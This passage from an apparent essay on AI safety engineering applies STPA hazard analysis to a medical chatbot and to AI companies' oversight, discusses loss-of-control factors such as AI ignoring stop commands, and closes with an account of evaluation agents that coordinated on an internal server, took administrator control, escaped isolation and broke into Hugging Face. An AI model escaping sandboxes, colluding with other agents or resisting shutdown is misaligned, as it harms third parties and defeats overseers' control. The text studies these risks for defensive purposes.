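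Chen and Metcalf would also prohibit AI where the stakes are too high "regardless of technical accuracy", such as in decisions about public benefits and criminal justice. A ban is easy to apply and needs no measurement. But officials also make mistakes about benefits, so a ban could leave claimants worse off if an AI system with a working appeal process made fewer. High stakes alone don't justify prohibiting that system, so Chen and Metcalf need an argument about rights or accountability.

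Herrmann (2024) wrote *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* for people who design and evaluate systems. He started with eight heuristics that he and two colleagues had derived from 17 papers. They had checked the heuristics against 306 problems in 13 cases from fields such as health care and manufacturing, but only one case involved problems with using AI. To update the heuristics, he searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 for guidelines on human-centred AI, narrowed 795 results to 13 papers and found five more through their reference lists. He then sorted the contents of all 18 papers into eight groups, including transparency, autonomy and safety.

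The revised heuristics contain advice an engineer can use. A member should always be able to tell whether he is talking to a person or an AI. People who don't understand an AI system's output should be able to ask a human expert. Herrmann also warns that stopping an automated process completely can be dangerous if some people involved don't know it has stopped. He prefers limited interruptions that staff can easily reverse. If the insurer switched off its chatbot at night without telling the nurses, members' messages might go unread until morning.

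| Baxter's problem | Chen and Metcalf's three questions | Herrmann's eight heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent terms | Partly solved: examples of social factors, but no strict definition | Mostly solved within his own scheme |
| Unclear boundaries | Remains: the list of social factors ends in "et cetera" | Partly solved: the analysis starts from people's tasks |
| Conflicting values | Partly solved: they side openly with workers and the public | Remains: he identifies conflicts but has no rule for settling them |
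| No success criteria | Partly solved: AI must prove effective, but by an unstated standard | Remains: no measures or limits |
| Analysis, not synthesis | Solved for some laws, hardly at all for software | Partly solved: some features to build |
| Weak multidisciplinarity | Partly solved: they recommend hiring social researchers | Partly solved: he combines work from several fields |
| Dated methods | Solved | Partly solved: AI literature up to 2024, but only one AI case |
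| No help finding stakeholders | Remains: they name broad groups | Remains: he includes people outside the system but not a way to find them |

Herrmann's scheme illustrates the conflict over values. Some guidelines call for accurate output, while others call for several different answers so that people can choose. A list of four possible causes might prompt a man with chest pain to think again, or it might let him pick the harmless one. Herrmann recognises the tension, but an engineer would have to test both versions to learn which is safer.

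The revised heuristics also need testing, because the AI-related additions come from published guidelines, whereas the original versions had to fit hundreds of real problems. An obvious test would be to count how many of fifty recorded AI failures the revised heuristics would have led a designer to notice.

### Who can stop a product that fails its tests

Supporters can reply that much of this guidance is not for engineers. Chen and Metcalf address policymakers, who decide what the law requires, so their advice is not defective just because engineers can't act on it. The reply is stronger when the main obstacle is a lack of authority, since an engineer may know exactly what is wrong with the chatbot and still be unable to delay its launch.

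In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) base this argument on the history of industrial disasters. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) They ask how useful a voluntary test for bias or security is if leaders routinely ship products that fail it. A failed test might still help a whistleblower, but only if someone protects and listens to whistleblowers.

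In several of the cases, people had the relevant information in time but their organisation disregarded it, so better tests would not have prevented the failure. Engineers repeatedly warned that launching the Challenger space shuttle in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor led them to launch anyway. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

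These cases show that ignoring warnings can be disastrous, but not how often AI companies ignore them. Kroll and colleagues chose known disasters, so they left out warnings that managers overruled without harm. A company that stopped for every warning might never release anything, including products that would prevent harm.

The most useful example from Kroll and colleagues is therefore a procedure that sets when people have to stop. Large technology companies use an error budget to decide when reliability takes priority over new features. If a website aims to answer 99.9% of requests, it can fail on 10,000 out of ten million. Once those failures are used up, the company delays new features until reliability recovers. Leaders can often override the rule, but Kroll and colleagues say company culture makes this deliberately difficult, and each override requires a formal review afterwards. The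 procedure works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

The insurer could similarly require its chief medical officer to suspend the chatbot once harm passes the agreed limit, and its board could commit to overruling her only in writing. However, a website's engineers learn about a failure within seconds, while the insurer may learn about a late hospital admission months afterwards, so it would also need a faster warning sign. For example, nurses could review 500 conversations a week and count those in which the chatbot failed to ask about emergency symptoms.

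A second difficulty is that a technology company loses money when its website fails, so it has its own reasons to keep the commitment. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outsiders such as regulators. An insurer that saves money when members stay away from hospital may have such a conflict. Kroll and colleagues also point out that safety aims to avoid the defined losses entirely, whereas an error budget aims to keep them within an allowance.

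Their argument also reveals a risk in Herrmann's main recommendation, which is to design organisational and social practices that compensate for AI's shortcomings. Kroll and colleagues describe a case in which a medical chatbot recommends an unsafe combination of medicines and people blame the nurse whose job was to catch its mistakes. The insurer's nurses can compensate for a weak model only if they have enough time and information, and the authority to contradict it; otherwise, they mostly serve to take the blame for its mistakes.

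The reply about the audience works well for Chen and Metcalf's sheet, but not for the older methods. Mumford's steps include detailed design, and sociotechnical systems engineering was meant for the people who specify and build systems. Baxter argues that such methods were hard to use even for their intended readers.

Managers need specific instructions too. Kroll and colleagues warn that managers can't install a safety culture like an operating system, which is probably true but gives them about as little to act on as Law's advice gave the engineer. Appointing an official critic may achieve little, because experiments with assigned devil's advocates found limited effects when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. An organisation can more easily act on the advice to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

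Researchers who work on the models themselves face a similar problem without an organisation to solve it for them. Someone who finds a way to make AI systems more obedient can't tell from the technique alone whether it will make people safer, because an obedient system will also help a user who wants to build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding how a model works internally may reveal a fault, or they may help companies build more powerful models sooner. Researchers have to consider who will use their work and for what, and there is no general method for doing that.

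This doesn't mean she should wait for a reliable forecast. If the greatest danger is that nobody will be able to make advanced AI follow anyone's intentions, research on obedience may be worth doing even though some people will misuse it. But she usually can't recall a published technique, whereas the insurer can decide in advance who may switch off its chatbot.

Even so, the chief medical officer can't halt a launch for breaking a requirement that nobody has written. The engineer who sat with the nurses found one such requirement by watching the right call. To find the others more systematically, Kroll and colleagues look to Leveson's methods, which include STPA, though they consider it an open question whether those methods will work as well for AI.

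## Deriving safety requirements from a system-level hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the most developed answer to the complaint that the sociotechnical view gives engineers nothing to build. Nancy Leveson of MIT devised it for aircraft, power plants and other dangerous systems that depend on software. An analyst starts from unacceptable outcomes and works down to requirements that an engineer can build and someone else can check, such as "the chatbot must have the member's phone number before it passes a conversation to a nurse".

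### Accidents without a broken part

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that might fail. Leveson's premise is that an accident can also happen when every part does what its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. The legs normally triggered these sensors when they unfolded too, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software had started running early, to spread out the processor's work, so it treated the signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

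Thomas (2024) describes the accident as a control loop that went wrong. A controller, here the software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which represents the state of the process. A false touchdown signal made the model show the lander on the ground, so the software issued a command that would have been correct if the lander had landed.

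The heartburn case follows the same pattern, because the chatbot represents the user as someone with indigestion. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, classify such cases as "unsafe but not unreliable". Testing each part against its specification would find no faults to repair.

### Dobbe's argument for using it on AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. In the lesson most relevant to engineers, Leveson had traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe thinks AI makes this problem worse because developers of high-stakes systems often have no principled way to determine the safety requirements.

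One of Dobbe's cases is the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016, when his Tesla drove into a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the car's automation to identify a truck in that position, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests two constraints: the car must prevent long lapses in the driver's attention, and it must use the vision system only where the system's mistakes cannot create a hazard.

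Another case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe tests the case against four conditions a controller has to meet: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to change the situation, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how it works. The Dutch authorities had the power to act, but they acted on illegitimate inputs, without safeguards, and with no model of what a false accusation would do to a family.

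Dobbe claims that analysts would have identified these hazards "naturally" if they had included the human side in their model, but he says this with hindsight, after a scandal. Analysts who overlooked the families when they designed the system could also have overlooked them in the hazard analysis. Dobbe concedes that it would be naive to expect these methods to apply straightforwardly to AI, whose flexibility makes the modelling difficult. He also warns that they reinforce the power of whoever does the modelling, and he wants the people at risk to take part.

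### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Suppose the insurer runs its chatbot through a clinic it owns. When a conversation suggests an emergency, the chatbot can escalate it to a nurse, who can phone the member.

The analysis starts with a list of losses from the people who have a stake in the system. Two will do here:

- L-1: A member dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late.
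- L-2: A member comes to harm through treatment that he did not need.

The analyst then looks for hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses:

- H-1: A member with an emergency believes that he can wait, and nobody corrects him in time. [L-1]
- H-2: Members with emergencies wait for a nurse behind members without them. [L-1]
- H-3: A member without an emergency believes that he has one. [L-2]

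The bracketed labels link each hazard to the loss it could cause. Leveson and Thomas also give rules for writing hazards, and most people's first attempt, "the chatbot gives unsafe advice", breaks two of them. It attributes the problem to one component, which discourages the analyst from looking at the others, and it uses the word "unsafe", which the hazard is supposed to define. "A member with chest pain uses the chatbot" isn't a hazard either, because although it could end in a death, the clinic can't prevent that situation while offering any medical advice.

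Leveson and Thomas suggest including in the system whatever its designers have some control over. This partly solves the problem of where to draw the system's boundary, which earlier sociotechnical methods also faced. The clinic's system includes the nurses' rota but not traffic on the way to hospital. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of companies doesn't control their rotas, so it would have to treat each customer's staffing as part of the environment, though it could analyse its own organisation in detail.

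The analyst derives a safety constraint by inverting the hazard. H-1 becomes "a member with an emergency must learn that he cannot wait, soon enough for treatment to work". A backup constraint covers the case where the hazard has already occurred: "if a member with an emergency believes that he can wait, someone must find out and reach him in time". Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as a nurse or a list of questions. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing one this early because a better one might turn up later.

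The choice of losses remains a judgement. If nobody had listed L-2, a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would satisfy every constraint.

### Step 2: who controls what

The analyst next draws up a control structure, which lists who can act on whom and what each of them finds out in return.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train, update or withdraw the model | Reports of emergencies that the model missed |
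| Clinic | Set the escalation rules, staff the rota, suspend the chatbot | Waiting times, late hospital admissions |
| Reviewing nurse | Phone the member, call an ambulance, close the case | The whole conversation, a phone number, the member's answers |
| Chatbot (the model and its software) | Ask questions, give advice, escalate | What the member types, whether a nurse has taken the case |
| Member | Wait, take a remedy, go to hospital | His symptoms, the advice he receives |

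The right-hand column follows from the responsibilities. If the nurse has to reach members with emergencies, she must know which conversations are urgent and how to contact the people in them. An engineer who checks this against the software may find that members can use the chatbot without logging in, so the nurse would have no number to call.

Gaps often become obvious at this stage, before any further analysis. For example, if nobody has arranged for the clinic to tell the developer about missed emergencies, the developer will keep updating the model without knowing about them. People may also receive information they can't act on. A nurse may notice that the chatbot never asks about breathing but have no way to get that changed.

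A control structure shows which commands people can give, but not whether anyone will obey them. For example, the nurse can phone the member, who might not answer.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the analysis can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process. An engineer with six weeks doesn't need to complete the table before moving on.

### Step 3: four ways for an escalation to go wrong

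Escalation is a control action because it changes what happens to the member next. Another analyst might treat it as feedback to the nurse, and such disagreements are common. Whether a control action is unsafe depends on the circumstances, so the analyst looks for four kinds of circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The chatbot does not escalate when a member with a heart attack reports only heartburn | H-1 |
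| Given | The chatbot escalates a mild complaint while urgent cases are waiting for a nurse | H-2 |
| Mistimed | The chatbot escalates after it has told the member to take an antacid and he has gone to bed | H-1 |
| Kept up for the wrong length of time | The chatbot cancels the escalation when the member stops typing, before a nurse has spoken to him | H-1 |

Designers could easily miss the last one, because cancelling inactive requests is a sensible way to keep a queue short. But a member may stop typing because he has collapsed. An escalation can also last too long. If the screen still shows that a call is coming after a nurse has closed the case, the member may wait by the phone when he should be on his way to hospital.

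Each row can become a constraint on the chatbot. The last becomes "the chatbot must keep an escalation open until a nurse has spoken to the member or passed the case to an ambulance crew". Implementing this constraint takes a few lines of code and an afternoon of testing.

The second row shows that escalating less often protects members who are already waiting but increases the risk of missing an emergency. STPA cannot resolve this conflict, so the clinic has to decide how to balance the two risks.

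### Step 4: from scenarios to requirements

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct action could fail to help. Beginners often get stuck here. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, therefore presented a more formal procedure, which also helps reviewers to find gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise it as four questions, which for the chatbot produce scenarios like these:

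| Where the problem lies | Scenario | Safety constraint | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller has the right information but decides badly | The man mentions his arm, but the escalation rule covers only "chest pain" | The chatbot must escalate every combination of symptoms on the doctors' emergency list | Engineer, once doctors have written the list |
| The controller's information is wrong, late or missing | The man does not mention his arm | The chatbot must ask about pain elsewhere and about breathing before it suggests a remedy for heartburn | Engineer |
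| The right action never arrives | The escalation goes to an inbox that nobody reads at night | A named nurse must be on duty whenever the chatbot is running | Clinic's managers |
| The action arrives but does not work | The nurse calls, and the man ignores an unknown number | The nurse must have a second way to reach the member | Engineer and managers |

A tester can check the requirement in the second row with saved messages. An engineer can meet it by training the model to ask the questions or by putting a fixed questionnaire in front of the model.

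In the medical chatbot trial, real people often left out symptoms, which gives the clinic a reason to start with that row. A thoughtful engineer might have written the same requirement without STPA, especially if she had watched nurses take calls. STPA's advantage should be in finding requirements she would have missed, such as keeping an escalation open after the member stops responding.

### When every part works and the help comes too late

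Timing requirements deserve separate treatment because a delay can cause a loss even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the clinic's doctors decide that a member with a suspected heart attack needs hospital care within 60 minutes of describing his symptoms. The chatbot takes 2 minutes to escalate, the nurse's call takes 3 and the journey takes 25. That leaves at most 30 minutes for a nurse to pick up the conversation.

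In fact it waits six hours. The chatbot recognises the emergency, the message arrives, and the nurse makes the right decision as soon as she reads it. The clinic may also meet its target of reviewing every conversation within eight hours. But the man reaches hospital after 390 minutes, so the escalation path breaches the constraint by five and a half hours although every part works as designed.

A more accurate model would not fix this. If the chatbot escalated instantly, the man would arrive two minutes sooner. An update that improved the chatbot's score on a model-level test could even have caused the delay. Say the nurses can review 10 conversations an hour, and the update catches more emergencies, which raises escalations from 9 an hour to 12. The queue then grows by 2 an hour. After 30 hours it holds 60 conversations, and the next member waits six hours.

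The engineer can add a requirement so that emergency advice doesn't wait for a nurse: "The chatbot must tell a member to call an ambulance within two minutes after he describes symptoms on the emergency list, whether or not a nurse has read the conversation." She can also sort the queue by urgency. Only managers can hire more nurses, and they would need enough to review more than 12 conversations an hour, because reviewing exactly 12 would keep the queue from growing but wouldn't shorten it.

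The 30-minute limit has to apply to each wait, because the clinic's average wait could be 20 minutes even if some members waited for two hours.

The ambulance message will alarm some people who only have heartburn (H-3), and the clinic would have to measure how often this happens.

### What analysts found at AI companies

Carlucci and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to companies that develop the most advanced AI models and use them internally to write code. They asked whether people could still check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no access to any company, so they modeled a generic developer on published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws.

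The best-known results come from Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA that checks whether a written plan for running a system is complete. The analysis modeled a published plan as a table, in which each row recorded a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and the feedback the controller receives. Across 21 rows, it identified about 50 points on which the plan was incomplete or inconsistent.

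For four control actions, they could not find anyone named as responsible:

- keeping the policy on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who produces them. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may well have people doing this work, so the gap they found is in what the public can verify, not necessarily in practice. Because they combined documents from several companies, a particular company may have fewer gaps than the composite, or different ones.

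The hazard analysis also found that an executive safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that nobody has the matching authority to withdraw it. However, a table in the analysis has the same officer making decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the gap seems to be only that the documents do not say who would withdraw a model that people are already using. That is still a serious omission, since a company may need to make that decision within hours.

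The table also lists the feedback for both of the safety officer's decisions as absent, a related gap that received less attention. The documents specify who decides but not what that person has to know first. At the clinic, this would be like giving the chief medical officer the power to suspend the chatbot without arranging for anyone to tell her about missed emergencies.

The STPA part of the study covered three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the AI coding agent itself. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team gives a stop command only after the agent has produced something harmful. The team might know what to do but have to wait for approval, or it might receive the warning late. The clinic's six-hour queue creates the same kind of delay.

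One resulting constraint requires oversight to have a delay "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". This compares a length of time with a speed, so no engineer could test it as written. It would need numbers like the clinic's, such as how long an agent takes to make an irreversible change and how long people take to notice and stop it.

The analysis was also uneven. The column for actions that stop too soon or continue too long was empty for all seven control actions. This makes sense for a single stop command, but someone can leave permissions in place too long. The researchers listed late removal of permissions under timing instead. They used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and another instance to group them into roughly 30 types, and they caution that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

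Carlucci and colleagues used a third method to study how working safeguards weaken over time. People grant exceptions one at a time, and the volume of code increases while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change may be reasonable, but all of them result from the same pressure for speed, so safeguards meant to back one another up weaken together. The researchers describe this as a possibility that companies should check, because only the companies have the records needed to confirm it.

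The analysis led to questions that testing the model could not have produced, and a company could answer many of them by giving a name and a deadline. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had similarly found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Neither study shows that fixing the gaps would prevent harm.

### Loss of control, one part of the loop at a time

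"Loss of control" can mean anything from a chatbot that staff cannot switch off to the end of human power over AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents and the basis of STPA, to give people with these different concerns a common vocabulary. STAMP treats safety as keeping a system within its constraints. On this account, people lose control whenever the system leaves those constraints and they cannot prevent it.

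Barrett and colleagues took a simple loop, with a human controller and a system that contains AI, and listed what could go wrong in each part:

- The controller's decisions: a company depends so heavily on a system that nobody is willing to switch it off.
- The controller's picture of the AI: staff overestimate the AI and use it for work that it cannot do, or underestimate it and rely on safeguards meant for something weaker.
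- The AI itself: it pursues goals that its designers did not intend and follows commands only when they don't interfere.
- The commands and feedback: an instruction arrives late, or the feedback is incomplete.

Timing and duration are likely to be especially difficult, because an AI system may act much faster than the people in charge of it. How long a safety rule stays in force also matters. A government might relax one after several years without an accident, even though the good record could be due to luck or to the rule itself.

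The list is useful as a set of prompts for step 4. An analyst at the clinic could go through it and realise that after a year of relying on the chatbot, the clinic might no longer have enough nurses to answer the phones, so it could not realistically suspend the chatbot. She could then require the clinic to keep enough staff to run without it.

But there is little evidence that the list improves an analysis. Barrett and colleagues tried it on one invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. They did not compare it with other approaches or cover systems with several interacting AI agents. They also say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

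### Who can act on the results

Engineers can meet constraints on what the software does, records or refuses to do. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives examples from an AI tool that helps people carry out STPA. The hazards included an unlogged call to the language model, results attributed to different model versions, and a report that the tool emailed while errors were unresolved. An engineer can log every call, record the model version with each result and block the email until someone fixes the errors.

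The clinic's engineer has a similar list. She can require a phone number, add the questions about symptoms, keep escalations open and send the ambulance message. She can also make the nurse's job easier. Dobbe reports that Leveson's principles for sharing control between people and machines include giving people enough time and feedback to act in small steps, and letting them notice and reverse a mistake before it does harm. A nurse who closes the wrong case should therefore be able to see the mistake and reopen the case.

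Managers have to deal with staffing, authority and incentives. An engineer can display the length of the queue, but she can't put another nurse on the night shift or decide who may suspend the chatbot. She can still make safety constraints in these areas harder to ignore. For example, if the software refuses to start a session when no nurse is on duty, managers have to staff the shift or openly remove the block.

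Some constraints depend on people outside the clinic. Hospitals hold the records of late admissions, and the clinic cannot order them to share these. The developer cannot force its customers to report missed emergencies. A regulator could require both. It could also require AI companies to name the person responsible for each of the four control actions that Carlucci and colleagues found unassigned. They recommend regular disclosure of how well safeguards work, with summaries for the public and full data for a designated auditor, because a written framework cannot show whether reviewers are keeping up.

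Dobbe makes the same division when he says that the results of STPA should inform both institutional arrangements and software requirements. This answers the objection about engineering guidance better than telling engineers that safety is everyone's business, because each constraint can be assigned to someone with the power to meet it. If nobody can meet a constraint, that is a reason to reconsider the launch.

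### What the method does not provide

STPA does not give probabilities. The clinic's analysis shows that a cancelled escalation could lead to a death, but not whether this would happen once in a thousand conversations or once in ten million. Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst can rank results by the losses they lead to, putting a path to a death ahead of a path to an unnecessary hospital visit. This ranking does not distinguish a common path to a death from an extremely rare one.

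Carlucci and colleagues decided not to rank their findings because estimating severity and likelihood would require incident histories and other records that companies do not publish. They thought figures based on public documents would look more precise than they were. The clinic, however, can count cases in its own logs. Once STPA has identified the cancelled escalation as a hazard, an engineer can search last month's logs for conversations that ended that way and ask a nurse to phone those members.

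STPA also cannot change how a model tends to behave when nothing stops it. An analyst can require the chatbot to ask about other symptoms, but somebody still has to work out how to train a model that asks at the right moment and understands the answer. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to solve alignment.

A hazard analysis can help limit how much safety depends on alignment. If an AI agent might ignore a stop command that conflicts with its goals, the analyst can add the constraint that shutting it down must not require its cooperation. An engineer could then stop the agent from outside by cutting off its computing power or its access. But this would not make the agent any better aligned, and a capable one might find a way around the constraint.

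Barrett and colleagues suggest that drawing a control structure for a future system would be worthwhile even if nobody could control that system, because it could show designers that they should not build it. That would be a valuable result if the analysis were reliable. But analysts may miss a control structure that would work, or overlook how one that seems to work would fail.

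## Checking whether a hazard analysis is reliable and worth its cost

The clinic's analyst noticed that the chatbot might cancel an escalation if a member collapsed and stopped typing. Another analyst with the same handbook might have missed this. Before the clinic relies on a hazard analysis, it needs to know how much the findings depend on who did the work, and whether acting on them prevents harm. Researchers have tested how consistent analysts are, with discouraging results, but there is much less evidence on whether acting on the findings prevents harm.

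### How well analysts agree

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared STPA with two other methods for analysing whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They measured intra-rater reliability, which is how closely a person's second analysis matches their first, and validity, which is how closely the results agree with a reference set.

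Suppose the reference list for the clinic's chatbot contains 40 risks, and a trained nurse lists 30, 20 of which match the reference list. She has 20 hits, 20 misses and 10 false alarms. Hulme and colleagues used this kind of scoring to test three methods. People using STPA listed the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

If people have trouble reproducing their own analyses, close agreement between two different people would be surprising, though these results do not measure it.

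The validity result is harder to interpret because the reference list may be incomplete. Dallat and Salmon found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that validity was poor for individuals using Net-HARMS but improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses. Experts then reviewed the false alarms and concluded that some might be credible risks, so an analyst can score lower for identifying a risk the experts overlooked.

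Pooling was not guaranteed to improve the results, because combining lists never removes hits but usually adds false alarms. The improvement gives the clinic a reason to ask several people to analyse the chatbot separately before they compare notes.

Methods for explaining accidents have similar problems. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, found no meaningful difference in intra-rater reliability between STAMP-CAST, which applies Leveson's theory to past accidents, and two alternatives. Their companion study of validity, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, concluded that researchers still had to show that such methods work before people could use them with confidence.

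### Comparison with older methods

STPA could still be worth using if the alternatives were worse. The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst lists how each part of a system could fail and what the consequences would be. At the clinic, an analyst using FMEA would readily find that the phone line could go down, but might not find the six-hour queue, because no part of the clinic fails when the queue grows. Carlucci and colleagues cited this reason when they rejected FMEA for AI companies.

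That argument is about what each method should find, and only a comparison can show what people find when they use it. Lynas and Haight, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, assessed four methods on three mining cases: driverless haulage, automated longwall mining and remote control of processing plants. The methods included STPA and FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are. They asked which methods were most effective at identifying risks and most acceptable to users. The answers are useful to a mine, but a method could identify many risks without making the mine safer.

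None of these studies compares accident rates between organisations that used a method and organisations that did not. Such a comparison would be difficult because an organisation that pays for STPA probably spends more on safety in other ways, so its good record might have another cause. Researchers would also need about 23,500 sessions in each group to detect a fall in harm from 20 to 10 members per 10,000 sessions. They would need more if they assigned whole clinics to the groups, because members of one clinic share nurses.

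### Why practitioners seldom use systemic methods

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, examined why accident investigators had not widely adopted methods that were popular with researchers. They found many obstacles to practitioners' awareness, adoption and use of these methods, and recommended that efforts to close the gap between research and practice focus on what practitioners need from an analysis. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, held interviews and focus groups with 29 safety experts, and their results supported the earlier findings about the gap.

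Low adoption is only weak evidence against the methods, but it means that most of the evidence comes from researchers, who may have more time and enthusiasm than a clinic's engineer. Studies of practitioners using the methods tend to be small. In *'Accident investigation in the wild'* (Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite, 2016), for example, six participants used STAMP to analyse data from a simulated investigation.

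Researchers have applied STPA to AI more recently. They include Shalaleh Rismani, who had earlier proposed the method at the Stanford workshop. Carlucci and colleagues report that it needed little adaptation. This is some evidence that people can use STPA on AI systems, but not that AI companies will use it or would have fewer accidents if they did.

### Making judgements auditable

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on who did the analysis. They write that other people, given the same documents, "would plausibly produce different control structures and different hazard sets". They consider this normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to make analysts' judgements "auditable rather than to eliminate them".

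This is a reasonable defence. Unlike an engineer's hunch, the analysis lets a reviewer at the clinic trace the requirement to keep an escalation open back to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a death, and dispute any of those steps.

But a reviewer can more easily check what the analyst wrote down than notice what the analyst left out, especially if the two share assumptions. Auditing also takes time, and the clinic has to pay somebody to read the analysis closely enough to disagree with it. A second, independent analysis costs more but can reveal omissions.

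### Two teams and the hazards neither found

Suppose two teams analyse the chatbot independently. One lists 40 unsafe control actions and the other lists 35, with 20 on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different actions, so the overlap is 20 of 55, or 36%.

The overlap can also help the clinic estimate how many unsafe control actions neither team found. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in the next catch carry a mark.

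Here the second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the unsafe control actions that exist, its list of 35 implies a total of 70:

40 × 35 ÷ 20 = 70

The teams have found 55, so about 15 remain.

This estimate assumes that the second team was no more likely to find an unsafe control action the first team had found than one it had missed. That is seldom true, because some unsafe control actions are obvious to everyone. These increase the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are.

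Suppose 15 of the 20 shared items were so obvious that any team would have listed them. Without those, the teams found 25 and 20 items and shared 5, so the estimated total is 25 × 20 ÷ 5 = 100. Adding back the 15 obvious items gives 115, which raises the estimated number of unsafe control actions that both teams missed from 15 to 60.

Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. Suppose the total of 70 is correct for everything the teams could have learned from the clinic's documents, but another 30 unsafe control actions involve shortcuts known only to the night nurses. If neither team spoke to those nurses, the lists and the estimate would stay the same, but the true number remaining would be 45.

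Poor matching can cause the opposite error. If five more unsafe control actions were on both lists but worded differently, the real overlap would be 25. The estimated total would fall to 56, with only about 6 left to find. Someone outside both teams should therefore decide what counts as the same item before seeing the lists.

The clinic would learn more from a third team with a different background than from another pair of engineers. If night nurses and ambulance crews listed 30 unsafe control actions and 20 of them were new, the estimate of 15 would have been too low.

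The second team found 15 items that the first had missed. If the team cost as much as 500 hours of nursing, the clinic should compare the harm it could prevent by acting on those items with the harm nurses could prevent in 500 hours of calls. One item might justify the whole fee if it was cheap to fix and the logs showed it happening every week.

### Comparing a list with later events

Two teams can agree that a hazard is real and both be wrong, so comparing a hazard list with later events is a harder test. The analyst publishes a dated list and specifies what would count as a match for each hazard and which organisations, events and period the test covers. After that period, judges who did not write the list count the matches, the incidents it missed and the hazards that never appeared.

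The judges should also score a comparison list, perhaps one that experienced engineers wrote in an afternoon without STPA. Otherwise, the STPA list might score well only because the dangers were common knowledge.

Carlucci and colleagues published the hazards they had identified in June 2026, using public documents from OpenAI and others. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This break-in, which was separate from AISI's exercise that month, allows a rough trial of the test, although nobody had set the criteria for a match in advance.

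### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and the internet, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server since May. An internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access around 26 May.

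On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. The server failed on 4 July, and responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

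Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

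METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and analysed them largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

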